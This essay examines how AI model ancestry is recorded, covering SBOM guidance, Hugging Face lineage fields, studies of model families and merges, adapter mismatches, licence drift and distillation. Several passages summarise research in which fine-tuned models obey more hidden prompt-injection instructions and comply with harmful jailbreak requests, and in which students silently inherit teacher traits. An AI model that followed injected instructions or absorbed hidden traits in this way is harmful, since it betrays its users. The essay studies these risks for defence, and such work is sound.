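The US government at one point proposed asking for this information. CISA's *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, a draft published for comment in August 2025, defined the dependency field to record either that one piece of software includes another or that "Component A is largely derived from Component B". The draft listed this as a major update and summarised it as "Require pedigree for all backported and forked software".

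SPDX's *Response to CISA SBOM Minimum Elements Draft* (2025) calls the phrase "largely derived from" "extremely subjective", since CISA gave no way to decide how much shared code is enough. It adds that a component either derives from another or doesn't, because a vulnerability can't affect 40 percent of a package. That argument is doubtful, since a fork may have removed the code that contains the flaw. SPDX wanted CISA to delete only the word "largely" and keep the link itself. But the only SPDX relationship it suggested for the field was `contains`, which doesn't express descent.

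CISA went further and removed derivation from the field altogether. In the final text of July 2026, the dependency field covers only components that another component needs in order to operate. The change log describes this as a minor update, meant to capture the minimum information an organisation needs to assess risk. It compares the final text with the 2021 version, so it gives no reason for abandoning the draft's wording. (CISA leaves any extra fields for AI to the separate G7 guidance.)

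The remaining guidance is a footnote about copied code. CISA expects a developer who uses another project to make an internal fork, name it and import it like any other package. If the developer has pasted in the code instead, the SBOM's author may list it as a dependency by "naming it as if it were a local fork". The SBOM then lists the pasted code as a component the software includes, rather than as something it descends from. CISA doesn't ask for a link from that entry to the original project.

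Whether the advice helps therefore depends on the name the author gives the pasted code. If the author lists it as "example-image, local fork", a security team that searches for `example-image` will probably find it. If the author calls it `editor-image` and adds nothing else, the SBOM can still meet CISA's minimum, but the search will find nothing.

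## What do model hubs record about a model's parents?

The `base_model` field on Hugging Face's model cards links a model to its parent, a kind of link that CISA left out of its SBOM baseline. Hugging Face uses the field to connect models into families. The field is optional, and it is empty for about a third of popular text models that descend from another model.

### The two lineage fields

The first field, `base_model`, holds the name of another model on the site, or a list of names. The second, `base_model_relation`, records how the uploader made the new model from its parents. Hugging Face recognises four relations: `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` and `merge`. With invented account names, the header for model D, the merge of B and C, could look like this:

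```
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model:
- user-one/model-b
- user-two/model-c
base_model_relation: merge
---
```

E's header would list `user-three/model-d` as the base model and `quantized` as the relation. Uploaders can type these lines themselves or use a form on the site. Many programs for uploading models also fill in some of the metadata automatically.

If an uploader names a parent but no relation, the site infers the relation. The documentation doesn't explain how, but users' reports suggest that it looks at the files. In *Update `base_model_relation` to `finetune`*, Aarsen, who works at Hugging Face, corrected the card of a fine-tune that the site had listed as quantized because its folder included files in ONNX, a format for running models on many kinds of hardware. The opposite mistake also happens. In *Base_model showing up as finetune*, a volunteer, bartowski, asks why the site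 lists a quantized model as a fine-tune. Another user attributed this to the lack of a model file in the main version of the folder, since bartowski kept each size on a separate Git branch.

Uploaders can fix such errors by setting the relation themselves. Until they do, anyone who estimates energy use from the label could assume many GPU-hours of training for a model that took a few minutes to quantize.

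### How the site draws the tree

A card links only to the model's parents, so the site has to find a model's derivatives by collecting every card that names it. The site combines the two fields into a searchable tag, such as `base_model:finetune:meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B`, and a "model tree" on each model's page links to the recorded fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions. A model's tree therefore depends on what the makers of its derivatives wrote on their cards.

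Publishers have some reason to get this right, because the tree helps people find their models. Snider and Virgil had labeled a fine-tune as quantized on one of their own model cards. Their note on the correction, *docs*, states that the site also uses the two fields to rank search results. The note also lists as a fine-tune what they call a "namespace fork" of a Google model, apparently a copy under their own account name, though none of the four relations fits a plain copy.

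Other hubs have similar records. OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, has a tree with the same four kinds of derivative, according to OpenCSG's *Model Tree*.

### What the header leaves out

Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a Git repository, so every version has a commit identifier, but the `base_model` field can hold only the repository's name. If B's maker uploads new weights after the merge, D's card will point to a model that D didn't come from. A lockfile would record the exact version.

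The header also has no place for the proportions of a merge. D's header is the same whether its maker used equal parts of B and C or nine parts of B to one of C. Some people publish the settings they gave to mergekit, a merging program, and *modelDNA* describes a way to estimate the proportions from the weights, but a program that reads only the header can't distinguish the two merges. Anyone who wanted to divide the footprints of B and C among their derivatives by share would need those proportions.

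In *Model Card* (mofosyne, 2024), a developer asked Hugging Face's programmers for more detailed parent records, with a separate entry for each parent giving details such as its author, version and web address. The staff declined to change `base_model` because other people's software relies on its present form. They accepted `base_model_sources` as a separate, optional field and asked uploaders to keep filling in the simpler `base_model` as well.

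GGUF, a file format that many quantized models use, has matching fields inside the model file, so a copy can keep its parents' names and versions after it leaves the hub. Neither the model card nor the GGUF file has a field for merge proportions. Hugging Face's current page on model cards doesn't mention `base_model_sources`, so few uploaders are likely to find it.

### A map of 1.8 million models

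The most detailed study of these fields so far is Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*. The researchers downloaded the card metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025 and linked each model to the parents on its card. Only 31 percent of the models had a link to another model in either direction, but these received 88 percent of all downloads. Most of that traffic went to base models, which had 82 percent of downloads, against 15 percent for derivatives. (The two groups overlap, because many derivatives have derivatives of their own.)

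Of the derivatives, 79 percent were fine-tunes, 19 percent quantized models and 2 percent merges. Chen and colleagues counted adapters as fine-tunes.

The paper gives 540,838 as both the number of derivatives and the number of links between models. It can't be both, because a merge normally has several parents. The figure seems to be the number of derivatives, since subtracting it from the 566,022 linked models leaves 25,184 that have derivatives but no recorded parent, which matches the number of families the paper reports. If each of the 12,799 merges has at least two recorded parents, there are at least 553,637 links.

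A family here means a model with no recorded parent and everything that descends from it. Four in five families had five or fewer models, but 117 had more than 1,000. The largest has 32,554 models. It descends from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, and nearly all of its members have that model recorded as their direct parent.

The average family had 29 models. If every linked model belonged to only one family, the average would be between 22 and 23, which means that many models must belong to more than one. Merging creates such models. For example, a merge of a Llama model with a Mistral model descends from both. Adding up the footprints of all the families would therefore count these models more than once.

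Chen and colleagues also traced every route from a model with no recorded parent to a model with no derivatives. They found just over a million of these chains, with an average length of six steps. About 6 percent were longer than 15 steps. The longest has 40 steps and runs from Command R, a language model by Cohere, to a model called `command-r-1-layer`.

The average overstates how far the typical model is from its origin, because it counts a model once for each chain that ends at it. In the five-model family, two chains end at E, so it is counted twice, and a merge of merges can be counted hundreds of times. Merges were the most common step in 48.5 percent of the chains, although they make up only 2 percent of derivatives.

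One merge, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65 parents. A quantized copy from the same account also lists 65, though it should list only the model it was made from. The uploader, or the program that made the copy, apparently reused the merge's header. In the same way, E's card could list B and C but leave out D, the merge. A reader could still trace E back to A, but wouldn't learn that D existed.

### How many parents are missing?

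To test how reliable these links are, Chen and colleagues checked some of them by hand. They randomly sampled 378 models from the 24,686 in the top tenth of text-generation models by downloads. Two researchers independently looked up where each model came from, using sources such as the developers' websites and code, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Models |
|---|---|
| Declared a parent, correctly | 172 |
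| Declared a parent, incorrectly | 5 |
| Declared no parent, but had one | 79 |
| Declared no parent, and had none | 122 |
| **Total** | **378** |

Of the 177 models that declared a parent, 172 (97.2 percent) did so correctly. Another 79 derivatives declared nothing, so 172 of the 251 true derivatives, or 68.5 percent, had a correct link. Some of the five errors may concern the relation rather than the parent, since the paper's example of a wrong entry is a model with the right parent and the wrong label. If all five were like that, 177 of 256 derivatives would name their parent, which raises the share only to 69.1 percent.

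A declared parent is therefore good evidence of a model's ancestry, at least among popular text models. An empty field does not reliably mean that a model has no parent, since 79 of the 201 models with an empty field (39 percent) had one. GitHub's SBOMs had the same weakness.

The more generations a model's history spans, the less likely the record is to be complete. Suppose each derivative has a 68.5 percent chance of having its parents correctly recorded, independent of its relatives. The chance that a history of three links is complete is then 0.685 × 0.685 × 0.685, or 32 percent. For six links it is 10 percent. The sample is fairly small, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the three-link figure could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent.

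Merges make a model's complete history harder to get but give a reader more ways to trace it back to the original model. E's history is complete only if the cards of E, D, B and C all list their parents, which has a 22 percent chance under the same assumption. A reader can learn that E descends from A if E's card, D's card and either B's or C's list their parents, which has a 42 percent chance. A search for every model affected by a flaw in A would therefore find E nearly twice as often as a carbon audit could account for every step that led to E.

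The assumption that omissions are independent is probably wrong. Someone who makes a chain of models with the same program tends to fill in every model card or none. If so, the calculation underestimates both how many long histories are complete and how many are missing several links.

The sample also covers only popular text models. Obscure models may have worse cards, although those uploaded by a program that fills in the field may have better ones. Applying the 39 percent figure to all 1.28 million models without a declared parent would be unsafe, because many of them are empty folders.

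### Why uploaders leave the field empty

Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that people overlook the field. Even Google overlooked it for `gemma-2b-it`, a chat version of its small Gemma model, so the chat model's card doesn't name the model it came from.

The four relations also don't cover everything people do to models. For example, the database company Qdrant published a quantized version of another developer's model in ONNX format and declared no parent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a relation for converting a model to another file format. A volunteer group, mlx-community, converted a small Qwen model to a format for Apple computers, and the site lists the result as a fine-tune.

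This second reason explains wrong labels better than it explains empty fields. Qdrant could have named the parent without naming a relation, or chosen `quantized`, which would have been correct but incomplete. Adding a "converted" option might improve the labels without persuading many more people to fill in the field.

The site's list also lacks pruning, which removes parts of a network, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Both are among the seven ways of reusing a model that *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. A distilled model may not reuse any of the larger model's weights, in which case it wouldn't count as a derivative under the definition used here, even though it couldn't exist without the larger model.

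All 40 steps in the chain from Command R are labeled "fine-tune", but this may be because no available label fits. The name `command-r-1-layer` suggests that its maker was removing layers from the network, perhaps one at a time. If so, most of the chain took almost no computing, and an estimate that assumed 40 rounds of training would be far too high.

Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no label for how they were made. They trained a program to predict the missing labels from each model's tags and its configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. The predictions raised the number of chains they could label from 31,795 to 131,788. The predicted labels are guesses, so they are more useful for describing the whole hub than for tracing a particular model.

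Configuration files can also contain a parent's name. The file for the chatbot `bigjoedata/rockchatbot` has a line with the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Software needs the configuration file to load the model, so an uploader is much less likely to leave it out than a voluntary field on the card. In this respect the file resembles a lockfile, although the chatbot presumably doesn't need that line.

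### Parents that disappear or change

Even a correct link to a parent model stops working if the parent is deleted. Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of Hugging Face from 12 March to 2 July 2025. In an average week, people added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190, of which about 127 were base models. These 127 had 299 direct derivatives, and counting later generations, the deletions left 528 models a week untraceable. At that rate, about 27,000 models a year would lose part of their recorded ancestry, equal to 5 percent of all the derivatives in the June 2025 data.

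If D's maker deletes D, E's card still names D, but the card that linked D to B and C is gone. If B's maker deletes B instead, a reader can still trace E back to A through C, but the record of the medical fine-tuning is lost. Deleting a base model does more damage to an adapter, which can't run unless the user has kept a copy of the base.

Some deletions are hard to avoid, such as those made because of licence or privacy problems or to replace outdated models. A hub could keep the card, or at least its two lineage fields, after the weights are gone. Chen and colleagues propose storing fixed snapshots of each model's ancestry, much as npm can freeze a program's dependencies. They also want Hugging Face to require a checksum of the base model on each derivative's card, so that the card would show exactly which version the derivative came from.

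The lack of a version number is a practical problem because base models change often. During the 17 weeks of the study, 13,666 base models were updated, more than a quarter of the 49,648 in the June data. Chen and colleagues identified updates by searching commit descriptions for words such as "update" or "fix", ignoring changes to documentation. Some of these commits probably changed supporting files but not the weights. Where the weights did change, the name in a derivative's `base_model` field now refers to at least two different models.

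Hugging Face has a field for announcing a model's successor, named `newer_version` in the paper and `new_version` in the documentation. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* tells publishers to add it to the older model's card, where it displays a banner linking to the new model. If the new model has its own successor, the banner links to the latest in the series.

Only 1,899 models, about 0.1 percent of the total, used the field for naming a successor. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 145,445 models that changed during the study and conclude that the site's metadata rarely reflects updates. The comparison is a little unfair, since the field is for a successor with its own page and an uploader who replaces the files in place has no use for it. No field records in-place updates, so a reader has to look through the repository's commits to find them.

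### Why other studies get different numbers

Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, mapped the same site on 30 June 2025, five days after Chen and colleagues. They also used the site's metadata, but added links from the pages that list a model's derivatives. Where the metadata was missing, they searched the cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Their map also includes 68,634 datasets, so in principle a reader can trace which data went into a model's ancestors.

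With these extra sources they should have found more derivatives. They found far fewer.

| Kind of derivative | Chen and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes and adapters | 427,475 | 194,465 |
| Quantized models | 100,564 | 98,143 |
| Merges | 12,799 | 13,028 |
| **Total** | **540,838** | **305,636** |

The two studies nearly agree on quantized models and merges, so the gap is almost entirely in fine-tunes and adapters. Neither paper explains it. One possible cause is a limit on how many links Rahman and colleagues collected. In their ranking of the most-used datasets, the top entry has exactly 300 fine-tunes, 300 adapters and 300 merges, and the second also has exactly 300 fine-tunes and 300 adapters, as if collection had stopped at 300 of each kind. Such a limit would shrink the largest families most. The Qwen1.5-0.5B family, with 32,554 models, isn't among their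 ten largest, and their largest has only 7,544 derivatives.

The dataset links may be unreliable. Several of the "datasets" in the same ranking, such as TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0, are well-known models, so the method seems to have mislabeled some parent models as training data.

Rahman and colleagues also report that only 50,156 models, or 2.79 percent, provide a model tree, which seems to contradict the other study's finding that 31 percent of models have links. The figure is close to the 49,648 models that Chen and colleagues found to have derivatives, so it may count only models with derivatives. The studies agree on the points where a limit would matter less. Both found the same longest chain, although Rahman and colleagues counted 39 steps instead of 40. They recorded about 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day, close to the weekly figures from Chen and colleagues.

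Searching the text of model cards can recover some missing parents, but probably not most of them. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives with recorded parents, nearly all of them fine-tunes, after removing the metadata from their cards. A simple program that picked out every model name in the remaining text found the right parent in 54.3 percent of cases, and in those cases the parent was almost always the first name on the card. People who leave the parent field empty may also write less in the text, so the method would probably do worse on their cards.

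Rahman and colleagues also tried their method on Kaggle, a data science site that hosts models. They could place 2,640 of its roughly 3,600 models on a map, and found fine-tunes and quantized models but no merges. Kaggle has too few models to change the overall findings.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* had four trained annotators look up whether each model came from another, instead of relying on metadata. They checked research papers and code where the model card was unclear. The sample was the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, which came to 2,875 different models and about half of all downloads.

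In this sample, fine-tunes accounted for 21 percent of downloads, models with further general training for 16 percent and quantized models for 4 percent. Derivatives therefore made up at least 41 percent of downloads, compared with 15 percent in the data from Chen and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably because the annotators found parents that the metadata lacks. But the two studies also counted downloads differently, over different periods and for different sets of models, so the gap doesn't measure how much is missing from the cards.

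For some of its results, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a derivative's downloads to its base model and that model's developer, rather than to the uploader. A million downloads of a volunteer's quantized copy of a Qwen model would then be credited to Alibaba instead of the volunteer. The study treats both methods as valid, but crediting the base model works only if somebody has recorded the parent. Otherwise, the copy looks like an original model and the volunteer gets the credit under either method.

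## Is a base model like a software dependency?

A base model usually isn't like a software dependency. A program and its packages stay separate, so a developer can replace a faulty package with a repaired one. Full fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, so the resulting model contains no separate copy of the original to replace. This makes a base model more like the original project behind a fork. Adapters are the exception, because they need their base model every time they run.

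### How a fix spreads

Suppose the laboratory discovers that model A gives dangerous advice about drug doses and releases a corrected version. If A were a package, B's maker could change a version number and reinstall. Because A is a model, B's maker has to fine-tune the corrected version on the medical texts again, which requires the data, the settings and a GPU. D's maker has to wait for new versions of B and C before merging again, and E's maker has to wait for the new D. The Log4j repair also spread one level at a time, but each level usually needed only a new release with an edited manifest.

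Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) write in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that a base model's fine-tuned versions become obsolete when its developer updates it. They and others have looked for a way to update those versions without retraining them. If B is a fine-tuned version of base model A, subtracting each of A's weights from the matching weight in B gives a list of changes, b, so that B = A + b. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call such a list a task vector. To update B, its maker adds b to the corrected A.

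Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* with two versions of Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama model. They took the weight changes that had turned the base Llama 3.0 into a version that follows instructions and added them to the base Llama 3.1.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
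|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, raw | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 plus the changes from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1, as fine-tuned by Meta | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

The resulting model follows instructions as well as Meta's own version but is much worse at harder maths. The shortcut probably didn't cause this gap. Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.0 scored only 28.8 on the same test, so the old changes were unlikely to raise the score much further.

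The shortcut works best between versions that are close together. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, and added the resulting changes from one snapshot to another. Before fine-tuning, the last snapshot scored 65.5 on school maths. Adding the changes from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly (75.5). Adding the changes from the earliest snapshot instead lowered the score to 19.6.

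These experiments measured skills such as maths, so it is unclear whether a safety fix in the new base would survive once the old changes are added. The method also requires the exact version of A that B came from. If B's maker subtracts a different version, b will include the difference between the two versions as well as the fine-tuning. Hugging Face's `base_model` field doesn't record the version.

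### Adapters need the right base

An adapter and its base fit CISA's definition of a dependency because the adapter can't operate without the base. A user can also load the adapter with a repaired base without asking the adapter's maker. The combination may not work, though, because the maker trained the adapter to modify one particular set of weights. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes this dependence as a problem whenever a developer updates the base.

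A large update to a base model can remove the parts that an adapter attaches to. *Heirloom* (2026) looks at personal adapters on phones, such as one with 17.4 million weights for the 1.7-billion-weight model Qwen3-1.7B. The newer base in its example has fewer layers, most of a different type, and its vocabulary is numbered differently. Companies that run many adapters then have to spend a lot on retraining. *ReLoRA* (2026) aims to reduce that cost by starting from the old adapter and the difference between the two bases.

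Small updates can be riskier, because the old adapter still loads. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found an adapter that was listed for Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3. It ran without an error message. When they added a set of adapters that included this one to Llama 3.1, the model's score on school maths fell by 21.7 percentage points. With a set that passed their checks, it fell by 9.2 points, and they traced almost all of the difference to the mismatched adapter.

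They also checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters, and only 6 both named exactly the right base and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Of the adapters that loaded, 66 percent were for a different base. Many of those probably work well on their own base, so the figure shows the risk of picking an adapter without checking, not the share that are broken.

The table compares the cases. An adapter whose maker has folded it into the base belongs in the third column.

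| | Package | Base of an adapter | Base of a full fine-tune | Parent of a merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at run time? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can a user swap in a fixed version? | Usually | Only if it closely matches the old one | No | No |
| How does a fix spread? | Update and reinstall | Load the new base, then test or retrain the adapter | Fine-tune again, or add the old changes to the new base | Fix the parents, then merge again |
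| Type of link | Inclusion | Inclusion and derivation | Derivation | Derivation |

A record of models therefore needs both types of link. Someone who runs an adapter has to know which base to install, while someone who runs a full fine-tune needs the base's name only to trace the model's history.

### Why nobody can find B by inspecting D

Merging hides a parent more thoroughly than fine-tuning does. If b and c are the changes that turned A into B and C, an equal merge works out like this:

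```
B = A + b
C = A + c
D = (B + C) / 2 = A + b/2 + c/2
```

If a weight is 0.50 in A, 0.58 in B and 0.46 in C, it is 0.52 in D. Someone who has only D can't tell whether 0.52 is the average of 0.58 and 0.46, the average of 0.51 and 0.53, or a value that came directly from training. Someone who also has A can work out that b and c, the changes from A to B and from A to C, add up to 0.04, but not how large each change is. D's billions of other weights don't help, because each adds two unknowns and only one equation.

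Someone who has C and D, and knows that D is an equal merge of B and C, can calculate B as 2D − C, which gives 1.04 − 0.46 = 0.58. So if B's maker deletes B from the hub, someone could use a good record of the merge to rebuild it, apart from small rounding errors.

Removing B's influence from D takes more information. In the example, subtracting b/2 from D leaves 0.48, which is A plus half of C's changes, but finding b requires copies of both A and B. Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on a real language model, GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments, calculated the resulting changes and subtracted them from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little loss of fluency. They could calculate the changes because they had made the toxic version themselves, whereas a security team that has only D can't calculate b.

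The team can still test whether a model descends from a suspected parent. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge, with each of its three known parents, and most of the comparison methods found a strong resemblance. But such a test requires access to the candidate parents, and a model hub holds millions of candidates.

Some merges are easier to trace to their source models. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that stacks whole layers from several models instead of averaging them. The popular Goliath-120b was made this way. If the maker doesn't change the number format, each layer is an exact copy, and a search for identical layers could find its source. Such a merge resembles a software fork that leaves most of the original files unchanged.

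### A saved recipe as a lockfile

Mergekit, the most detailed source of such recipes, is a free program by the company Arcee. It reads a short configuration file and writes the merged model. For D, the file could look like this:

```
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: user-one/model-b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
  - model: user-two/model-c
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
dtype: bfloat16
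```

Here `linear` means a weighted average, and `bfloat16` is the number format for the result. Model A doesn't appear because averaging B and C doesn't require it. Methods that work with the changes b and c need A, and their files list it as the base model.

Goddard and colleagues write that these files make recipes "easily repeatable, shareable, and remixable". They don't report whether two people who run the same file get identical models. The file above wouldn't guarantee it, since, like the `base_model` field, it gives the parents' names but not their versions. A merge could have its own equivalent of a lockfile, shown here with invented identifiers:

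```
parent    user-one/model-b   version 4e1a...   sha256-7c20...   weight 0.5
parent    user-two/model-c   version 90bd...   sha256-e5f8...   weight 0.5
method    linear, bfloat16
program   mergekit 1.0.0
seed      none needed
```

Averaging doesn't involve chance, so anyone with the same parent files, proportions, vocabulary settings and version of the program should get the same weights, except perhaps for tiny rounding differences between types of chip. If their file's hash matches that of the published D, the recipe is almost certainly the true one. This check is practical because mergekit can run on an ordinary processor. To check a fine-tune the same way, an outsider would need the training data and have to repeat the training.

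Some methods do involve chance. DARE, for example, discards a random share of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Two people who use different random seeds will discard different changes and get different weights, even if the two models behave much alike. Rebuilding a model exactly therefore requires the seed and a program that turns it into the same random choices.

Published recipes often fall short of this. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) gives the full configuration for two DARE merges of the same parents. One gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B a weight of 0.2 and a second model 0.6, and the other reverses the weights. Hugging Face's parent fields couldn't record that difference. But the recipes include no seed or versions, and they identify the second model only as `SFT-v1`, which is apparently a name from the researchers'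 own computer and not one that other people can use to download it.

Some users add a line such as `random_seed: 42` to their mergekit files. Arcee's *mergekit* page lists neither a seed nor a version among the main fields, although the list isn't exhaustive and there may be other ways to set them. Mergekit already writes a draft model card for each merge. If it also wrote the parents' hashes and the seed, merging would produce the record automatically, as installing software can produce a lockfile. This would help most with merges made in several stages, which mergekit can run from a single file. The intermediate models may never appear on the hub, so the recipe may be the only evidence that they existed.

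### Do risks pass from parent to child?

When a security team finds a vulnerable version of Log4j in a program, it knows the faulty code is there, even if an attacker can't reach it. A flaw in a base model is harder to trace. Chen and colleagues tested this on 105 pairs of a popular base model and a model made from it. In 75 pairs the derived model was a fine-tune, and the other 30 came from four sets of quantized models and eight merges.

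They measured three risks: how often a model added false details when summarising news articles (hallucination), how often it complied with a set of 520 harmful requests (jailbreaks), and how often it obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in the text it was working on (prompt injection). The table shows the median change from parent to child in percentage points, with the range in brackets. The ranges seem to leave out a few extreme cases.

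| Risk | Full fine-tuning (19 pairs) | Adapter-style tuning (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −6 (−21 to +7) | 0 (−1 to 0) |
| Jailbreaks | −3 (−15 to +36) | −4 (−9 to +1) |
| Prompt injection | +22 (+16 to +36) | 0 (−8 to +3) |

Adapter-style tuning mostly left the parent's risks as they were. Chen and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning amplifies risks, but their numbers support this clearly only for prompt injection. Hallucination mostly fell, and jailbreaks went in both directions. (The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of *faithful* summaries, which would reverse that result, but it also says that a higher rate is worse, so the definition is probably a slip.)

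Many popular fine-tunes teach a raw model to follow instructions, which may also make it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. If so, the purpose of the training may matter more than the method. People may also choose adapters for lighter changes, so the comparison doesn't prove that switching to an adapter would make a given project safer.

For the other 40 fine-tunes, which used less common methods or had unclear records, the median rise in prompt injection was 11 points. Models quantized to eight or four bits per weight mostly behaved like their parents. At two bits, hallucination tended to rise, while jailbreaks and prompt injection often fell sharply, possibly because the models were so damaged that they were worse at following any instruction, including harmful ones.

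Merged models seldom hallucinated at a rate near their parents' average. In one group the merged model hallucinated almost as often as its worst parent, and in two others it came close to the best one. Eight merges are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. Aharon and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hammoud and colleagues that one badly trained parent can spoil the merged model. Knowing that B is unsafe is therefore a good reason to test D, but it doesn't establish whether D is unsafe.

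Most of these tests cover a single step, but Chen and colleagues also followed six longer chains and found the same patterns in most of them. They propose a public database of flaws in models, similar to the catalogue of software vulnerabilities but with each model's ancestry included. Users could search it to find which descendants to test, but they couldn't conclude from the search alone that every descendant is vulnerable. With software, finding the affected package version is nearly enough to conclude that.

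### Family resemblance and changing licences

Derivatives may also inherit their parents' metadata. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the metadata text of related models, which included details such as task, language and licence. They scored the similarity of two models by counting the terms in each text and giving rarer terms more weight.

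Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Two fine-tunes of one base were also more alike, on average, than either was to the base. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so the researchers infer that fine-tuning tends to change models in the same direction.

Part of the similarity between sibling models may come from how people fill in the model cards. Two fine-tunes of model A both carry a tag with A's name, which A itself lacks. Many cards are also generated by the same software. About 30 percent of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. The study didn't compare weights, so it doesn't show that sibling models behave alike.

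The findings on licences matter more for a lineage record. Of 320,065 links between a parent and a child, nearly 48,000 (14.98 percent) joined models with different licences. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, Laufer and colleagues noted which direction of switching was more common. They then looked for a single ranking of the licences that fitted as many of these directions as possible. The best ranking fitted 132 of the 140 directions and 84 percent of all the individual changes.

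The licences near the top of the ranking are mostly restrictive, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, while those near the bottom are more permissive. The Gemma licence bans certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Yet when a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms.

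A later abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes these licence changes as "often in violation" of the original terms. That is plausible for Gemma, but the study compared licence names and didn't examine individual cases. An uploader may have permission, or may mean the MIT label to cover only their own modifications. Others may have kept a template's default licence.

In an SBOM, each package keeps its own licence entry, so a company's lawyers can read the terms of every component. A derivative model usually has one licence field, and whoever fills it in can replace the parent's terms with a single word. Some developers leave the field blank. Chen and colleagues found no licence for 28 percent of the popular text models they sampled. A record that links each model to its ancestors would let a program compare the licences along the chain and flag where a restriction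 disappears.

### Descent without shared weights

A distilled model, called the student, can learn a great deal from the model it imitates, called the teacher, without containing any of the teacher's weights. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, from the teacher's complete answers, or from scores based on the teacher's judgement.

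DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the parents in the published recipes above, has both kinds of ancestor. It started with the weights of a Llama model and was trained on data from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons step by step. A model card that lists only the Llama model leaves out the source of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues want Hugging Face to add a distillation label for such cases.

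One reason to record teachers is that a student can learn more from them than the intended skill. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can recite parts of its training data, a student that trains on its answers may learn that data too. This could spread a licensing or privacy problem from teacher to student.

A model can also inherit traits from a teacher model through training data that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The numbers didn't mention cats, but student models trained on them sometimes became fond of cats. Similar experiments have worked with several OpenAI models, a Qwen model and a Gemma model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that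 students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, and warns that people who read the training data may not notice anything wrong. The effect may depend on training with LoRA, as the first title suggests, so it may be less general than it first seemed. Where it does occur, knowing which model was the teacher is a better clue to the student's traits than the training data.

A deliberate mark can survive distillation too. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, into two teacher models and trained student models on their output. A detector flagged 79 percent of one student's texts and 81 percent of the other's, compared with about 1.4 percent for students of unmarked teachers. This lets a developer test for a copied model, but only if they marked the teacher beforehand.

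*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tries to trace a distilled model's individual outputs back to the models it learned from, and treats this as a question of lineage.

Such a lineage has no obvious stopping point. A model trained on another model's output probabilities clearly has that model as a teacher. The case is less clear when a model is fine-tuned on a public dataset that includes some chatbot answers, and its maker may not know which chatbot wrote them. Zephyr, a small chat model, was trained partly on stronger models' rankings of answers, so some of its teachers supplied judgments. Any model trained on recent web pages has also been trained on some AI-written text. If all of these counted, nearly every new model would descend from nearly every popular chatbot, and the record would be useless for tracing ancestry. The phrase "largely derived from" in CISA's draft SBOM rules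 raised a similar problem.

A developer can also train a model on its own best answers, which makes the model its own teacher. An ancestry graph that recorded only model names would then contain a loop, and a program following the links could run forever. Links between exact versions avoid this, because the teacher is always an earlier version than the student.

Developers may also prefer not to disclose which models' output they trained on. *Extracting alignment data in open models* notes that developers already train on the output of strong competing models. Anthropic has accused rivals of learning from its Claude models through millions of queries. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether this is theft if nobody owns the copyright in AI output. While that remains in dispute, a developer who fills in a "teacher" field may be giving a competitor evidence for a legal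 claim. Many teachers are also closed models with no page on the hub to link to.

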